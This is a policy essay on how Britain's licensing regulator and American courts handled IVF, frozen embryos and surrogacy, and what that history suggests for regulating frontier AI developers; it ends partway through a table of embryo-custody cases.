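# Licensing or Litigation: What the Regulation of Assisted Reproduction Suggests for Frontier AI

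## Why compare the regulation of IVF with the regulation of AI?

In vitro fertilization (IVF) means fertilizing an egg outside the body and transferring the resulting embryo to a uterus. In the simplest form of IVF, a doctor gives a woman hormones so that her ovaries ripen several eggs at once, collects the eggs, and mixes them with sperm in a dish. About three days later, the doctor places one or more of the embryos in her uterus. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on July 25, 1978.

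By 1983 doctors had also achieved pregnancies with frozen and thawed embryos and with donated eggs. Both steps raised legal questions. A frozen embryo can stay in storage for years while the couple who made it divorce, die or change their minds. Egg donation means that the woman who gives birth need not be the genetic mother. This made possible a new form of surrogacy, the practice of carrying a pregnancy for other people who will raise the child. Surrogates before IVF were the genetic mothers of the children they bore, but a surrogate could now carry an embryo made from other people's eggs and sperm. The term assisted reproduction covers IVF, freezing, donation and surrogacy.

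Britain responded to IVF with a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which grew out of an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock and has licensed clinics and embryo research since 1991. The United States left most questions to state courts. Governments now face a similar choice about the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and IVF offers several decades of evidence on how each approach turns out.

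### Permission before, lawsuits after

The state tests people before it gives them a license to drive alone, and it can take the license away if they drive badly. A licensing regulator is a permanent public body that does the same for an industry. Firms need its permission before they start, and it can inspect them, set conditions and withdraw the permission.

Litigation begins after something has gone wrong. Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor, breaks a wrist and sues the shop. No official approved the shop's mopping routine in advance. A court decides whether the shop took reasonable care, and if it did not, the shop pays. The shopper is suing under tort law, which lets people seek compensation from someone whose wrongful conduct harmed them. Other shops can read the ruling and put up warning signs. In piecemeal litigation, the rules for a whole field build up this way, one dispute at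 a time, from existing tort, contract, family and property law.

The two approaches differ in who has to act as well as when. A regulator can inspect a clinic that nobody has complained about, while a court has to wait for a person with a grievance, a lawyer and a defendant worth suing. Almost every field, including IVF, has some of both. British clinics can end up in court, and a 1992 federal statute, which Chertman calls "light-touch legislation" in *The Pursuit of Parenthood*, requires American clinics to report their success rates every year. So the two countries differ in emphasis, though the difference is large.

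Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, and a single model can write software, draft a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Training takes so much computing power that few firms can compete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers.

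### Four problems for law

People often complain that the law has fallen behind technology, but the complaint is usually vague. In *Understanding Legal Responses to Technological Change of In Vitro Fertilization*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2005) tried to work out what it means. She argues that a technology matters to law when it makes new conduct feasible. A statute on IVF, for example, would have made little sense before the 1970s. Many inventions raise no legal difficulty (her example is the electric can opener). The others raise one or more of four problems, and Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found the same four in fields as different as railroads, computing and the internet.

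Both IVF and AI may need new limits. Some early critics wanted to ban IVF outright. They failed in Britain, Australia and the United States, but narrower worries remained, including what scientists might do with embryos in a laboratory. Britain eventually barred researchers from growing embryos beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of an early structure called the primitive streak if that came sooner. A similar question for AI is whether a company should be free to build a system that might escape its operators' control. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe (2026), in *AI Systems*, observed that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, studies what models do but not what they should do. She asked ministers to consider something like the Warnock inquiry to fill the gap.

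Existing rules may also give no clear answer. Courts know how to divide property between divorcing spouses and how to award custody of children, but a frozen embryo is not clearly either property or a child, and in one Tennessee divorce three courts each gave a different answer. It is similarly unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service. If it is a product, a person it harms may be able to sue the maker under strict liability, which applies even when the maker took reasonable care. If it is a service, that person will usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take such care. Bennett Moses recounts a similar dispute from the mid-twentieth century, when computers spread through business and lawyers argued over whether software was tangible property for sales tax purposes.

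A clear rule can rest on a fact that is no longer true. The woman who gave birth to a child used to be its genetic mother too, so nobody had to ask whether pregnancy or genetics made her the mother. Egg donation and surrogacy made it possible for one woman to carry a child conceived from another woman's egg. A statute that names the birth mother as the legal mother still gives an answer in a surrogacy case, but its drafters were not choosing between two women. One can still think the old rule is right, but it needs a new justification.

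Something similar is happening to AI rules that pick out models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended such rules as a first filter for risky models, and noted that capabilities were then rising through ever larger training runs. Capabilities now track training compute less closely, because better training methods let a newer model match an older one on less compute. Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, around the time developers turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. *Training Compute Thresholds* did also advise regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

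The remaining problem is that a rule may now cover too much or too little. In 1984 Virginia banned the sale of natural body parts, presumably with kidneys in mind, but made an exception for hair, blood and other self-replicating body fluids. Eggs do not replicate themselves, so the ban also covered payments to egg donors until the legislature exempted them in 1991. Other laws covered too little. According to Bennett Moses, forty-two states had laws on sperm donation in 2001, often requiring tests for disease, but those laws did not apply to eggs unless they were amended.

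Compute thresholds can go wrong in the same way. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including those trained with more than 10^25 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold meant for the most powerful models would then cover many ordinary ones unless, as Epoch AI points out, regulators keep raising it.

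Bennett Moses illustrates why statutes have more trouble with scope than judge-made law does. The example is a rule that anyone who drives a horse-drawn carriage into a pedestrian must pay for the injury, careless or not. If a legislature wrote the rule, it cannot cover automobiles, however well the reason behind it applies to them, because the text mentions only horse-drawn carriages. If judges made the rule, a later judge can extend it to automobiles or decline to, and until one decides, drivers and pedestrians don't know whether it applies. Case law is therefore easier to adapt than a statute but may take longer to become clear.

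All this makes it unlikely that one institution will be best at everything. In a 1996 book on law and bioethics, the legal scholar Roger Dworkin argued that we should presume biomedical advances need no legal response and, where they do need one, try the common law (the law that judges build up through their decisions) before legislation. Bennett Moses thinks this is too sweeping, but she is just as wary of assuming that every new technology needs a new statute. She treats courts, legislatures and markets as imperfect alternatives whose merits depend on the problem. That seems right, and it matters for AI because courts are well placed to settle a dispute over one embryo but have much less opportunity to stop a practice that has not yet hurt anybody.

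### What makes IVF a useful comparison

In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, draws lessons for AI from the histories of IVF, the space race and the internet. Of the three, she finds the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s the most similar to today's arguments over AI.

IVF now seems ordinary, but it caused alarm when it was new. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, denounced it, and the British MP Leo Abse asked how far people should "play God". Catholic doctrine condemned it, and some doctors called it unethical to experiment when so little was known about the effects on children. In the 1980s some feminist groups opposed it because they thought it transferred power away from women. Most Americans, however, accepted IVF from the start. Polls that Bennett Moses cites put acceptance at 60% in 1978, the year the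 first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born, and at 75% in 1994.

IVF also quickly became a business. Private practices with no hospital affiliation made up 11% of American IVF practices in 1983 and 32% by 1988, according to figures Chertman takes from congressional hearings. Clinics that cut corners or invented their success rates prompted six such hearings between 1984 and 1989. In Britain, the HFEA has described a "rise to dominance" of commercial clinics since Warnock's day. AI is even more commercial. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that a Stanford index tracked for 2022. He also thinks that technology companies have left government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned". That description would not fit fertility clinics, so lessons from IVF about enforcement apply less strongly to AI.

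IVF is a useful comparison because countries with similar legal traditions regulated it differently. Britain, the United States and Australia all have common-law systems, and all three became leaders in the technique. Britain licensed it, but most American states did not, and Louisiana gave an embryo in a dish the legal status of a person. Within Australia, the state of Victoria passed the world's first IVF statute in 1984, while neighboring New South Wales relied mainly on professional guidelines. The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, since constitutions and political cultures also differed.

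Chesterman objects to Harding's use of the example. He argues that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, enabling people to have a child when they otherwise could not, and that this makes red lines beyond that goal easier to debate and draw. The objection is strong, because an inspector at an IVF clinic knows roughly what a good result looks like, while a good result is harder to describe for a model that does many different jobs. But it counts mainly against copying Britain's particular rules. We can still learn from how a regulator behaves once it exists and how courts cope without one.

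Comparing IVF with AI suggests hypotheses about regulation but does not prove them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports that history supplies no direct counterfactuals and that a single case is a very small sample. If licensing served IVF patients well, that is a reason to ask whether licensing AI would serve the public well, but the answer has to come from facts about AI.

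### Five tests

Safety is the obvious test of regulation in both fields. It concerns the health of women who undergo fertility treatment and of the children born from it, and in AI it concerns both users and people affected by a model they never chose to use.

A system can prevent most injuries and still settle disputes unfairly. Fairness depends on whether similar cases end in similar ways, whether ordinary people can afford to have a dispute decided, and who gets a hearing. Bennett Moses observes that in disputes over frozen embryos, courts gave controlling weight to the rights of the people who had provided the eggs and sperm, since they were the parties to the case. Some state legislatures, where other groups had influence, chose to protect the embryo.

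Britain's early start in regulating IVF can be seen as evidence that regulation can last, or as a reason it may fall behind. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* calls it extraordinary that a system based on recommendations made only six years after the first IVF birth has lasted so well. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker took pride in the same history but warned that being first "risks us falling behind" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Keeping up with AI will be harder for any regulator because the models improve so quickly.

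Public consent is a measure of whether people accept the rules and the technology they govern. Warnock's committee took this seriously, and wrote in its report that people wanted "some principles or other" to govern the new techniques. The mere existence of limits can reassure people, whether or not those limits protect them, so consent needs to be scored separately from safety.

Cost also matters in choosing between lawsuits and regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), an economic analysis, includes administrative costs among the four factors that should decide the choice. Inspectors' salaries and lawyers' fees are much easier to count than the losses from treatments and products that arrive late or are never offered.

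## How did Britain come to license IVF, and why did the United States not?

When Louise Brown was born, neither Britain nor the United States had a law on IVF. Her birth alarmed politicians in both countries, and each government turned to an advisory panel. The American panel concluded in 1979 that embryo research was acceptable within limits. It proposed a cutoff of 14 days, five years before Britain's panel, the Warnock Committee, recommended the same limit. Britain then passed a statute and created a regulator based on its panel's advice, while the American government ignored the advice it received.

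### The Warnock Committee

In 1982 the British government asked Warnock to chair its inquiry into human fertilization and embryology. Her fifteen colleagues came from science, medicine, law, theology and social work, and the most senior scientist was the biologist Anne McLaren. Besides IVF, they had to consider surrogacy, egg and sperm donation, freezing, sex selection and research on embryos. They met eighteen times in just under twenty-one months.

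Nearly 300 organizations and specialists sent the committee evidence, as did 695 members of the public. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, reviewed the organizations' surviving submissions and found no consensus on the moral status of the embryo. Few used philosophical language, and many discussed only the science. The public's letters were more one-sided. The sociologist Franklin, in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, found the committee's own tally from late 1983, which lists 8 letters in favor of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. The members could hardly overlook a ratio of about fifty to one against, although people who write to an inquiry are a poor sample of the public.

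The committee's members all supported IVF but disagreed about research on embryos. The two were hard to separate, because early IVF usually failed and doctors could not improve it without studying embryos. In a 2016 talk that BioNews reported, Warnock recalled that the members soon agreed on this point, and that the harder question was how to limit the research.

The committee declined to say when life begins, which it considered "a matter of belief as much as science". It concluded instead that the law should give an embryo some protection, but less than a person. Hammond-Browning calls this approach utilitarian, meaning that the members weighed the possible benefits of research against the objections to it. People who believed that an embryo has a full right to life from conception could not accept this compromise. Seven of the sixteen members dissented from the recommendations on research,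 and creating embryos specially for experiments met the most resistance.

The majority recommended that Parliament allow research, including research on specially created embryos, and make it a crime to use an embryo outside the body without permission. A new statutory authority would license laboratories and fertility clinics. The members had precedents for licensing in the briefing papers they had read on how Britain controlled animal experiments, genetic manipulation and dangerous pathogens. After the decisive meeting, the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, told the Home Office that members had in mind something like the proposals for licensing animal experiments.

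### Why the committee counted days

At that meeting, on November 9, 1983, the members spent the whole day on embryo research. Officials had listed possible cutoffs: five or six days after fertilization, when an embryo would begin to implant in the womb; eleven or twelve, when it would finish; or fourteen. A Home Office inspector had suggested twenty. The officials also warned that many proposed limits merely reflected how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, so a technical breakthrough would remove the reason for them.

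McLaren's knowledge of embryology helped the committee find a better reason. For about the first two weeks, most of an embryo's cells are developing into the placenta and the surrounding membranes. The fetus develops from a small group of cells called the embryonic disc. At around 14 days, a faint line called the primitive streak starts to form at one end of the disc. Usually one streak forms, but there may be none, or there may be two, in which case twins can develop. Croft remembered this as the argument that won over most of the committee, since nobody can say before the streak appears whether the embryo will become one individual. Warnock added in her 2016 talk that an embryo at this stage has no nervous system and so cannot suffer.

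In a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague, Warnock explained why she preferred a limit in days to one based on the streak itself. Another scientist might argue that a different developmental point was more important, or a researcher might say that a particular embryo was developing slowly, but days can be counted on a calendar. She wanted what lawyers call a bright-line rule, which gives a clear answer without weighing the facts of each case.

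The statute that followed uses both, whichever comes first, so an embryo that develops slowly gets no extra time. Any time the embryo spends in a freezer does not count.

Critics have always called the number arbitrary, and some of the people who chose it came close to agreeing. Croft described the justification as "a bit tortuous" and said there was no point at which an embryo becomes special. Warnock wrote in an October 1983 memo that she personally had no objection to experiments at any stage but accepted that public feeling required a limit. Franklin does not think arbitrariness is a serious fault in a legal line, as long as people can debate and change it. She is more critical of the committee for presenting a social compromise as if it rested on biology, which she calls the weakest link in the settlement.

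It helped that the committee's 14-day limit ruled out only experiments that scientists could not yet do. In 1984 no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for anywhere near 14 days, and researchers took more than thirty years to reach day 13.

### From the report to the Act

Many members of Parliament disliked the report. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned research on IVF embryos, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. If it had passed, Britain might now be an example of early prohibition rather than of licensing.

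In March 1985, before Parliament had decided how to regulate IVF, the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. According to an archive catalog entry, AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, it issued separate licenses for infertility treatment and research, and its members normally visited each applicant center before the authority made a decision. Ministers had little involvement. When an MP asked about the new body in April 1986, the government replied that it had noted the first annual report "with interest", according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament.

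The authority had no legal powers, so it could embarrass a clinic but not close it. It took away the license of a London clinic that rejected its guideline on how many embryos to transfer at once, but the clinic could lawfully carry on because no law required a license. In October 1989 the MP Harriet Harman asked whether the government would put the scheme on a statutory basis and which clinics had lost their licenses. The minister promised legislation "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989).

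In her 1998 article *The Regulation of Technology*, Warnock wrote that published guidelines may be enough to regulate a profession if the public has grounds to trust its members to follow them, or at least to submit to inspection. Otherwise, she argued, Parliament has to act. She also warned against acting quickly, because she thought laws that respond to a newspaper scare are usually bad. In her view, an inquiry should spend time explaining the subject to the public, which anonymous civil servants cannot do.

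Britain was slow to legislate. The government published its plans in 1987 and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes Parliament's change of mind to scientists who presented a united front while their religious opponents became more divided. Warnock thought the six-year delay had helped because it gave people time to get used to embryo research. Franklin points out that Warnock and McLaren also lobbied almost constantly during those years. These explanations are broadly compatible, since the delay would probably have done little if nobody had used it to argue for the research.

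### How the HFEA works

Parliament set the outer limits itself, and the HFEA cannot waive them. No license can authorize anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or to place a human embryo in an animal. Breaking the 14-day limit carries up to ten years in prison. Any change to these limits has to go back to Parliament.

The HFEA decides what to license within those limits. Anyone who wants to create, store or use human embryos outside the body needs a license, and treatment, storage and research each require a separate one. Each license names an individual, called the person responsible, who supervises the work and answers to the regulator if something goes wrong. That person must make sure that the staff are suitable, the equipment and procedures are sound, and the center keeps to the conditions of its license.

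The HFEA also writes a code of practice. Breaking the code is not a crime in itself, but the HFEA can take a breach into account in licensing decisions. The code lets the HFEA change what it expects of clinics without a new statute.

Inspectors visit centers and write reports, which committees use to decide whether to grant or renew a license. An Executive Licensing Panel handles many of these decisions. In July 2026, for instance, it considered an inspection report and renewed a research license in Coventry for three years, according to HFEA's *Latest decisions on clinics*. A separate Licence Committee can suspend a license and restore it. According to HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 25 September 2024* (2024), the committee's chair told the board that it had recently lifted one clinic's suspension. At the same meeting, the Statutory Approvals Committee, which deals with requests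 for special permission, reported that it had approved most of the applications at its last three meetings.

The HFEA refused few licenses from the beginning. In its first year 157 centers applied, and it refused two clinics and two research projects, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992). Most centers may have already improved under the voluntary scheme, or the new authority may have been easy to satisfy. The refusal rate does not show which explanation is right, and it leaves out any clinic that never applied because it expected to fail.

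Research projects go through several checks. *Live imaging of late-stage preimplantation human embryos reveals de novo mitotic errors*, a study of how cells divide in embryos that couples had donated after treatment, lists the checks on its own project. Independent experts and HFEA committees reviewed the proposal, and a research ethics committee outside the HFEA reviewed it separately. Inspectors visited several times after the license was granted. The couples had to give informed consent and received no payment.

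Clinics must send the HFEA details of treatments, donors and births for a permanent register. The HFEA uses the register to publish success rates, and people conceived from donated eggs or sperm can apply for information about the donor. Clinics must also report serious mistakes and near misses. If the HFEA is worried about a clinic, it can add conditions to the license, suspend it or revoke it. Clinics pay for much of this system through fees and pass part of the cost on to patients.

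The HFEA is subject to judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body has acted within its legal powers. In 2005 an opponent of embryo testing argued that the HFEA had no power to license testing embryos for a tissue match with a sick sibling. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that it did. The judges ruled only on what Parliament had allowed the HFEA to do and left the ethical decision to the regulator.

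The recent history of one London clinic, the Homerton Fertility Centre, shows the licensing system under strain. The HFEA inspected the clinic in February 2023, rated it four out of five and extended its license until 2026, according to a statement from the charity director Sarah Norcross published by the Science Media Centre. On March 8, 2024, the HFEA suspended the license. The hospital trust that ran the clinic told patients about three incidents in the previous year involving freezing errors, after which a small number of embryos had either not survived or could not be found, the Progress Educational Trust reported.

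The HFEA let patients who had already started medication finish their treatment, and it required the clinic to keep storing eggs, sperm and embryos safely (HFEA). An abrupt closure would have hurt the people the suspension was meant to protect. The case is evidence both for and against licensing. A good inspection rating had neither prevented nor predicted the errors, but the regulator could stop new treatments at once, without waiting for a patient to sue and win.

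The HFEA itself says in its strategy for 2025 to 2028 that the 1990 Act is partly out of date, and it asks for a broader and more proportionate set of enforcement powers. The Act assumed that all treatment would happen in a licensed physical clinic. Fertility companies now offer advice and tests online, often from abroad, and the HFEA says it would need a change in the law to regulate some of them.

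### The American panel and the 1992 law

A week after Louise Brown's birth, a committee of the US House of Representatives wanted to know why the government's Ethics Advisory Board had not yet met. The health department had promised to convene the board to study IVF, and did so in September 1978. *The New Abortion* (Fox and Ziegler, 2025) uses archives to reconstruct what happened next. The board held public hearings in cities including Boston, Seattle, Kansas City and Dallas, mostly about whether the federal government should pay for IVF research.

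Some witnesses who opposed abortion said that IVF killed embryos, but others thought it might be acceptable if doctors destroyed none. Some supporters of IVF worried that only the rich could afford it. Witnesses on both sides feared it would be used to screen out disabled children, and several thought that basic health care for the poor should come first.

The board unanimously concluded that research on IVF could be ethical if it aimed to treat infertility, used eggs and sperm from married couples, and stopped 14 days after fertilization. The Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick, a member of the board, had suggested the time limit. The board's report described the existing law as "confused, at best" and treated federal funding as a first step toward legislation to permit and regulate IVF.

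None of this happened. The anti-abortion group Americans United for Life organized a campaign against funding that produced, by its own count, more than 12,000 letters and 40,000 signatures. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, delayed the report and then allowed more months for public comment. His successor, Patricia Harris, was told in a confidential memo that acting could help hundreds of thousands of couples but would bring public protest and a bad reaction in Congress. She did nothing with the report and let the board lapse.

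After the lapse, the department could not fund IVF research, because federal rules required such a board to review it first. Since 1996 Congress has also barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. The federal government often controls research by attaching conditions to its grants, so by funding no IVF research it gave up one of its main ways of influencing the field, and the work continued in private clinics.

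Congress returned to the subject several times. After the first American IVF birth in 1981, Senator Orrin Hatch suggested banning new clinics until Congress could hold hearings. Representative Al Gore held hearings on possible regulations in 1984. The only major result was the 1992 reporting law, the Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act. Its sponsor, Representative Ron Wyden, was concerned about clinics that exaggerated a patient's chances of taking home a baby.

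The law has no effective penalty. A clinic that refuses to report may lose its membership of the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, the field's professional body, but its doctors can continue to practice. The law also sets no rules on how many embryos a doctor may transfer or who may donate eggs. Fox and Ziegler think this narrowness helps explain why the law passed, and they note that the industry helped write it. The law still did some good, because few clinics had reported their results before it and reporting became normal afterward.

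In the United States, federal regulations require egg and sperm donors to be tested for infectious diseases, states license doctors, and private organizations accredit laboratories. But nobody has the HFEA's combination of powers. If an American clinic transfers one couple's embryo to another woman, the couple can sue, but no specialist regulator can suspend the clinic's license to offer IVF.

### Did abortion politics keep regulators away?

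Most scholars attribute the United States' failure to license IVF to the politics of abortion. In 1973 the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, and the fight over that decision made any law about embryos politically dangerous. The historian Margaret Marsh and the gynecologist Wanda Ronner, whose work Fox and Ziegler discuss, argue that polarization over abortion and related questions made it harder for Congress to agree on anything about IVF.

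Fox and Ziegler find this explanation puzzling. American legislatures passed many abortion laws in the same decades, so controversy did not stop them from legislating. And if IVF was part of the abortion conflict, it is odd that the movements on each side said so little about it. Fox and Ziegler argue that both movements found the lack of regulation convenient.

Opponents of abortion had trouble explaining why a technique for making babies was not pro-life. They also feared that attacking it would damage their campaign against *Roe*, and their adversaries gave them reason to fear this. In 1981 the National Organization for Women told Congress that a proposed constitutional amendment to protect fetuses would severely restrict IVF. In a 1989 Supreme Court case, a lawyer for an abortion clinic argued that a Missouri law declaring that life begins at conception would make IVF murder. The state's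 lawyer answered that the declaration had no such effect.

Abortion-rights groups had settled on arguing that government should stay out of reproductive decisions, which made it awkward to ask for a federal fertility regulator. They also disagreed about IVF and surrogacy, and kept their coalition together by staying silent on the subject. Some feminists thought these practices helped women who could not conceive, while others thought they served wealthy couples and might exploit poorer women.

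This account improves on the usual explanation but doesn't really replace it. Abortion is still the main cause, but it led politicians and campaigners to avoid the subject more than to fight over it. Harris's memo fits both explanations, since she avoided the subject because she feared a fight.

Abortion divided British politics too, and according to Franklin, conservative campaigners hoped to use the regulation of IVF to overturn the 1967 Abortion Act, but embryo research still became legal. One reason was probably that the Warnock Committee's leading members defended a compromise for six years after it reported, while the American board disappeared soon after its own report. The two countries' constitutions probably mattered too. A British government with a majority in the Commons can find time for a bill and expect it to pass, and the resulting law can cover the whole country. In the United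 States, family law and the licensing of doctors belong mainly to the states, and many Republicans in Congress wanted to leave IVF to the states as well.

In *The Past Is Prologue*, the law professor Kimberly Mutcherson (2025) argues that Fox and Ziegler pay too little attention to who the patients were. She argues that American law has long restricted the reproduction of poor women and women of color while protecting that of more favored groups. The public pictures IVF patients as white, married, well-off couples, whom legislators tend to leave alone. Her best evidence is the response to a February 2024 ruling by Alabama's highest court that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful-death law. Clinics stopped treatment, and within weeks a conservative legislature gave them broad immunity. Legislators have been much slower to clarify abortion bans that doctors blame for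 delays in emergency care.

Mutcherson's argument explains very well why no state banned IVF. Wealthy patients are usually good at getting the protection they want, though, so it explains less well why Congress did so little to protect patients. Many of them may have cared more about easy access than close supervision, but showing this would require separate evidence.

The disagreement extends to what should happen now. Fox and Ziegler propose a federal law that would license clinics, collect better data and override state bans on IVF. Mutcherson calls the proposal politically naive and possibly harmful, since the officials running a federal system might be hostile to some of the people who need it. The objection applies to licensing in general, because regulators can misuse the power to refuse permission, and whoever wins the next election may choose the regulators.

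### Is the Warnock Committee a model for AI?

In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding argues that Warnock's committee found a middle way between banning a frightening technology and leaving it to scientists. In her account, clear limits reassured the public, and the resulting trust and legal certainty allowed research and investment to grow. BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, a summary of an interview with her, says that British regulation became a "gold standard" by taking the politics out of IVF. Harding also considers it important that a philosopher led the inquiry, because she does not think technologists should govern AI on their own.

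Her claim about trust has good support. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by more than three to one to stop embryo research, but five years later it accepted the research with a strict limit. The HFEA later approved several controversial techniques, and Franklin cites a comparison by the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who found that such work had gone "markedly more smoothly" in Britain than in other Western countries. The limit was not the only reason, though, because the thousands of healthy IVF babies born in the same period must have reassured people too.

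The evidence that regulation encouraged investment is much weaker. Franklin says that effective regulation helped British governments offer researchers a stable and predictable environment, which people in the field consider vital. That is a plausible reason to invest, but she gives no investment figures. The American experience also counts against any strong claim that investment depends on regulation. American fertility clinics grew from a handful to a few hundred by the 1990s with no licensing regulator, so IVF could evidently attract private money without one.

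Clinics and laboratories may differ here. A clinic earns money from patients, who will pay for treatment as long as it is legal. A company that hopes to develop a therapy from embryo research may wait ten years for a return, so it has more reason to care whether the law will change. Harding's argument is therefore more convincing for research than for treatment, but it needs figures on private research spending before and after 1990, ideally from several countries. Without them, it is safer to conclude only that licensing did not stop a commercial fertility industry from growing in Britain.

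Another objection is that companies, rather than states, drive AI, and Simon Chesterman's figures on who releases leading models support this view. The contrast with IVF is easy to overstate, because the British state did not drive IVF at the start either. In 1971, the Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, the scientist and the doctor who later made Louise Brown's birth possible. By 1985, the same council was helping the doctors' professional college run the voluntary licensing scheme. Researchers who wanted public grants and doctors who wanted the respect of their profession had good reasons to cooperate.

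Warnock saw that this might not last. In her 1998 article on biotechnology, she wrote that large sums of money, patents and competition between companies were producing secrecy that made inspection or monitoring "nearly impossible". She expected more legislation as a result, since professional self-regulation depends on being able to see what the professionals are doing. Her reasoning applies more strongly to AI developers, who compete harder and depend far less on public grants or a professional college. A voluntary authority like the one of 1985 would have little influence over them, so an AI regulator would need legal powers of inspection from the start.

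## How did courts settle disputes over frozen embryos and surrogacy?

Regulators can inspect how embryos are stored, but that does not settle who should have them when the couple who made them separate. Britain's 1990 Act included a rule for this. Most American states had no statute on the question, so judges relied on divorce, contract and privacy law. The contrast is less clear for surrogacy, because Britain never licensed it as it did IVF and left much of the decision-making to judges.

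### Three courts and seven embryos

Mary Sue and Junior Davis married in 1980. After five pregnancies in her fallopian tubes, Mary Sue could no longer conceive naturally. An attempt to adopt failed, as did several attempts at IVF that cost $35,000 in total. In December 1988 a doctor in Knoxville, Tennessee, collected nine more eggs and fertilized them. The clinic transferred two of the embryos and froze the other seven. Mary Sue did not become pregnant, and Junior filed for divorce in February 1989.

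In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), Mary Sue and Junior Davis agreed on every term of their divorce except what to do with their frozen embryos. Mary Sue wanted to use them, and Junior wanted to keep them frozen until he decided whether to become a father outside marriage. They had never signed an agreement about spare embryos. According to the Tennessee Supreme Court's opinion, the clinic was apparently moving at the time, and the treatment could not be delayed while someone found the consent forms.

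The trial judge, W. Dale Young, ruled in September 1989 that the embryos were children. He relied on testimony from the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune that they were "tiny persons". Young therefore asked what was in the children's best interests, as he would in an ordinary custody case, and awarded them to Mary Sue so that they had a chance of being born. The state's supreme court later wrote that this ruling would doubtless have had the effect of outlawing IVF programs in Tennessee.

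The Court of Appeals reversed the decision a year later. It held that Junior had a constitutional right not to become a father when no pregnancy had begun, and it gave the former couple joint control. This did little to settle the dispute. Experts had testified that the embryos would survive about two years in the freezer, so Junior could win by refusing to agree to anything.

Mary Sue and Junior had both remarried by the time the case reached the Tennessee Supreme Court. She now wanted to donate the embryos to a childless couple, and he wanted the clinic to discard them. In June 1992 the court held that the embryos were neither persons nor property but fell into an "interim category" that deserved special respect. That did not settle the case, because it did not determine which of the two should control the embryos.

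The court then set out how judges should decide future cases. If the couple agree now, the judge should do what they want. If they disagree, the judge should enforce any agreement they made earlier. If they made none, the judge should weigh their interests. The person who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily win, as long as the other has a reasonable chance of becoming a parent some other way. If the other person has no such chance, the judge should consider letting them use the embryos. Someone who only wants to give the embryos to another couple should lose.

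The Davises had no agreement, so the court weighed their interests. Junior's parents had divorced when he was five. He grew up in a home for boys, visited his mother once a month and saw his father only three more times. He strongly opposed having a child who would not live with both parents. If he won, Mary Sue would have to live with knowing that her treatment had been futile. The court thought his burden was heavier, though it said the case would have been closer if she had still wanted the embryos for herself.

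Scholars had proposed several simpler rules, such as always giving control to the woman, because IVF demands more of her, or dividing the embryos equally. The court admitted that any of these would be easier to apply, but weighed the parties' interests instead. Because clinics and patients needed guidance, it also ruled that judges should enforce prior agreements, although the Davises had none. In doing so it acted rather like a legislature, with one couple's divorce as its main evidence. Zhang and Chapman report in *Davis v. Davis (1992)* that the US Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 1993, four years after Junior filed for divorce.

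### How other states answered

*Davis* did not bind courts outside Tennessee, but Fox and Ziegler write that after the ruling, clinics around the country had patients sign forms about what should happen to their embryos if they separated, divorced or died. Many clinics already did this. Bennett Moses cites a 1989 survey in which 23 of 25 programs that froze embryos required patients to choose in advance. *Davis* suggested that courts would enforce such forms, and courts in other states soon had to decide whether to do so.

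| Case | The dispute | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kass v. Kass* (New York, 1998) | The wife wanted to use five embryos. The husband relied on a form that gave them to research. | The court enforced the form. |
| *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (Massachusetts, 2000) | The wife relied on a form that gave her the embryos if the couple separated. | The court refused to enforce an agreement that would make someone a parent against his or her will. |
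| *J.B. v. M.B.* (New Jersey, 2001) | The husband, already a father, wanted to donate the embryos. The wife objected. | The wife won. Either partner may change their mind until someone uses or destroys the embryos. |
| *Litowitz v. Litowitz* (Washington, 2002) | The wife wanted a surrogate to carry embryos made with donor eggs. The husband wanted to donate them to another couple. | The court upheld a contract to destroy the embryos after five years. |
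| *In re Marriage of Witten* (Iowa, 2003) | The wife wanted to use 17 embryos, and the husband objected. | Neither may use or destroy them unless both agree. |

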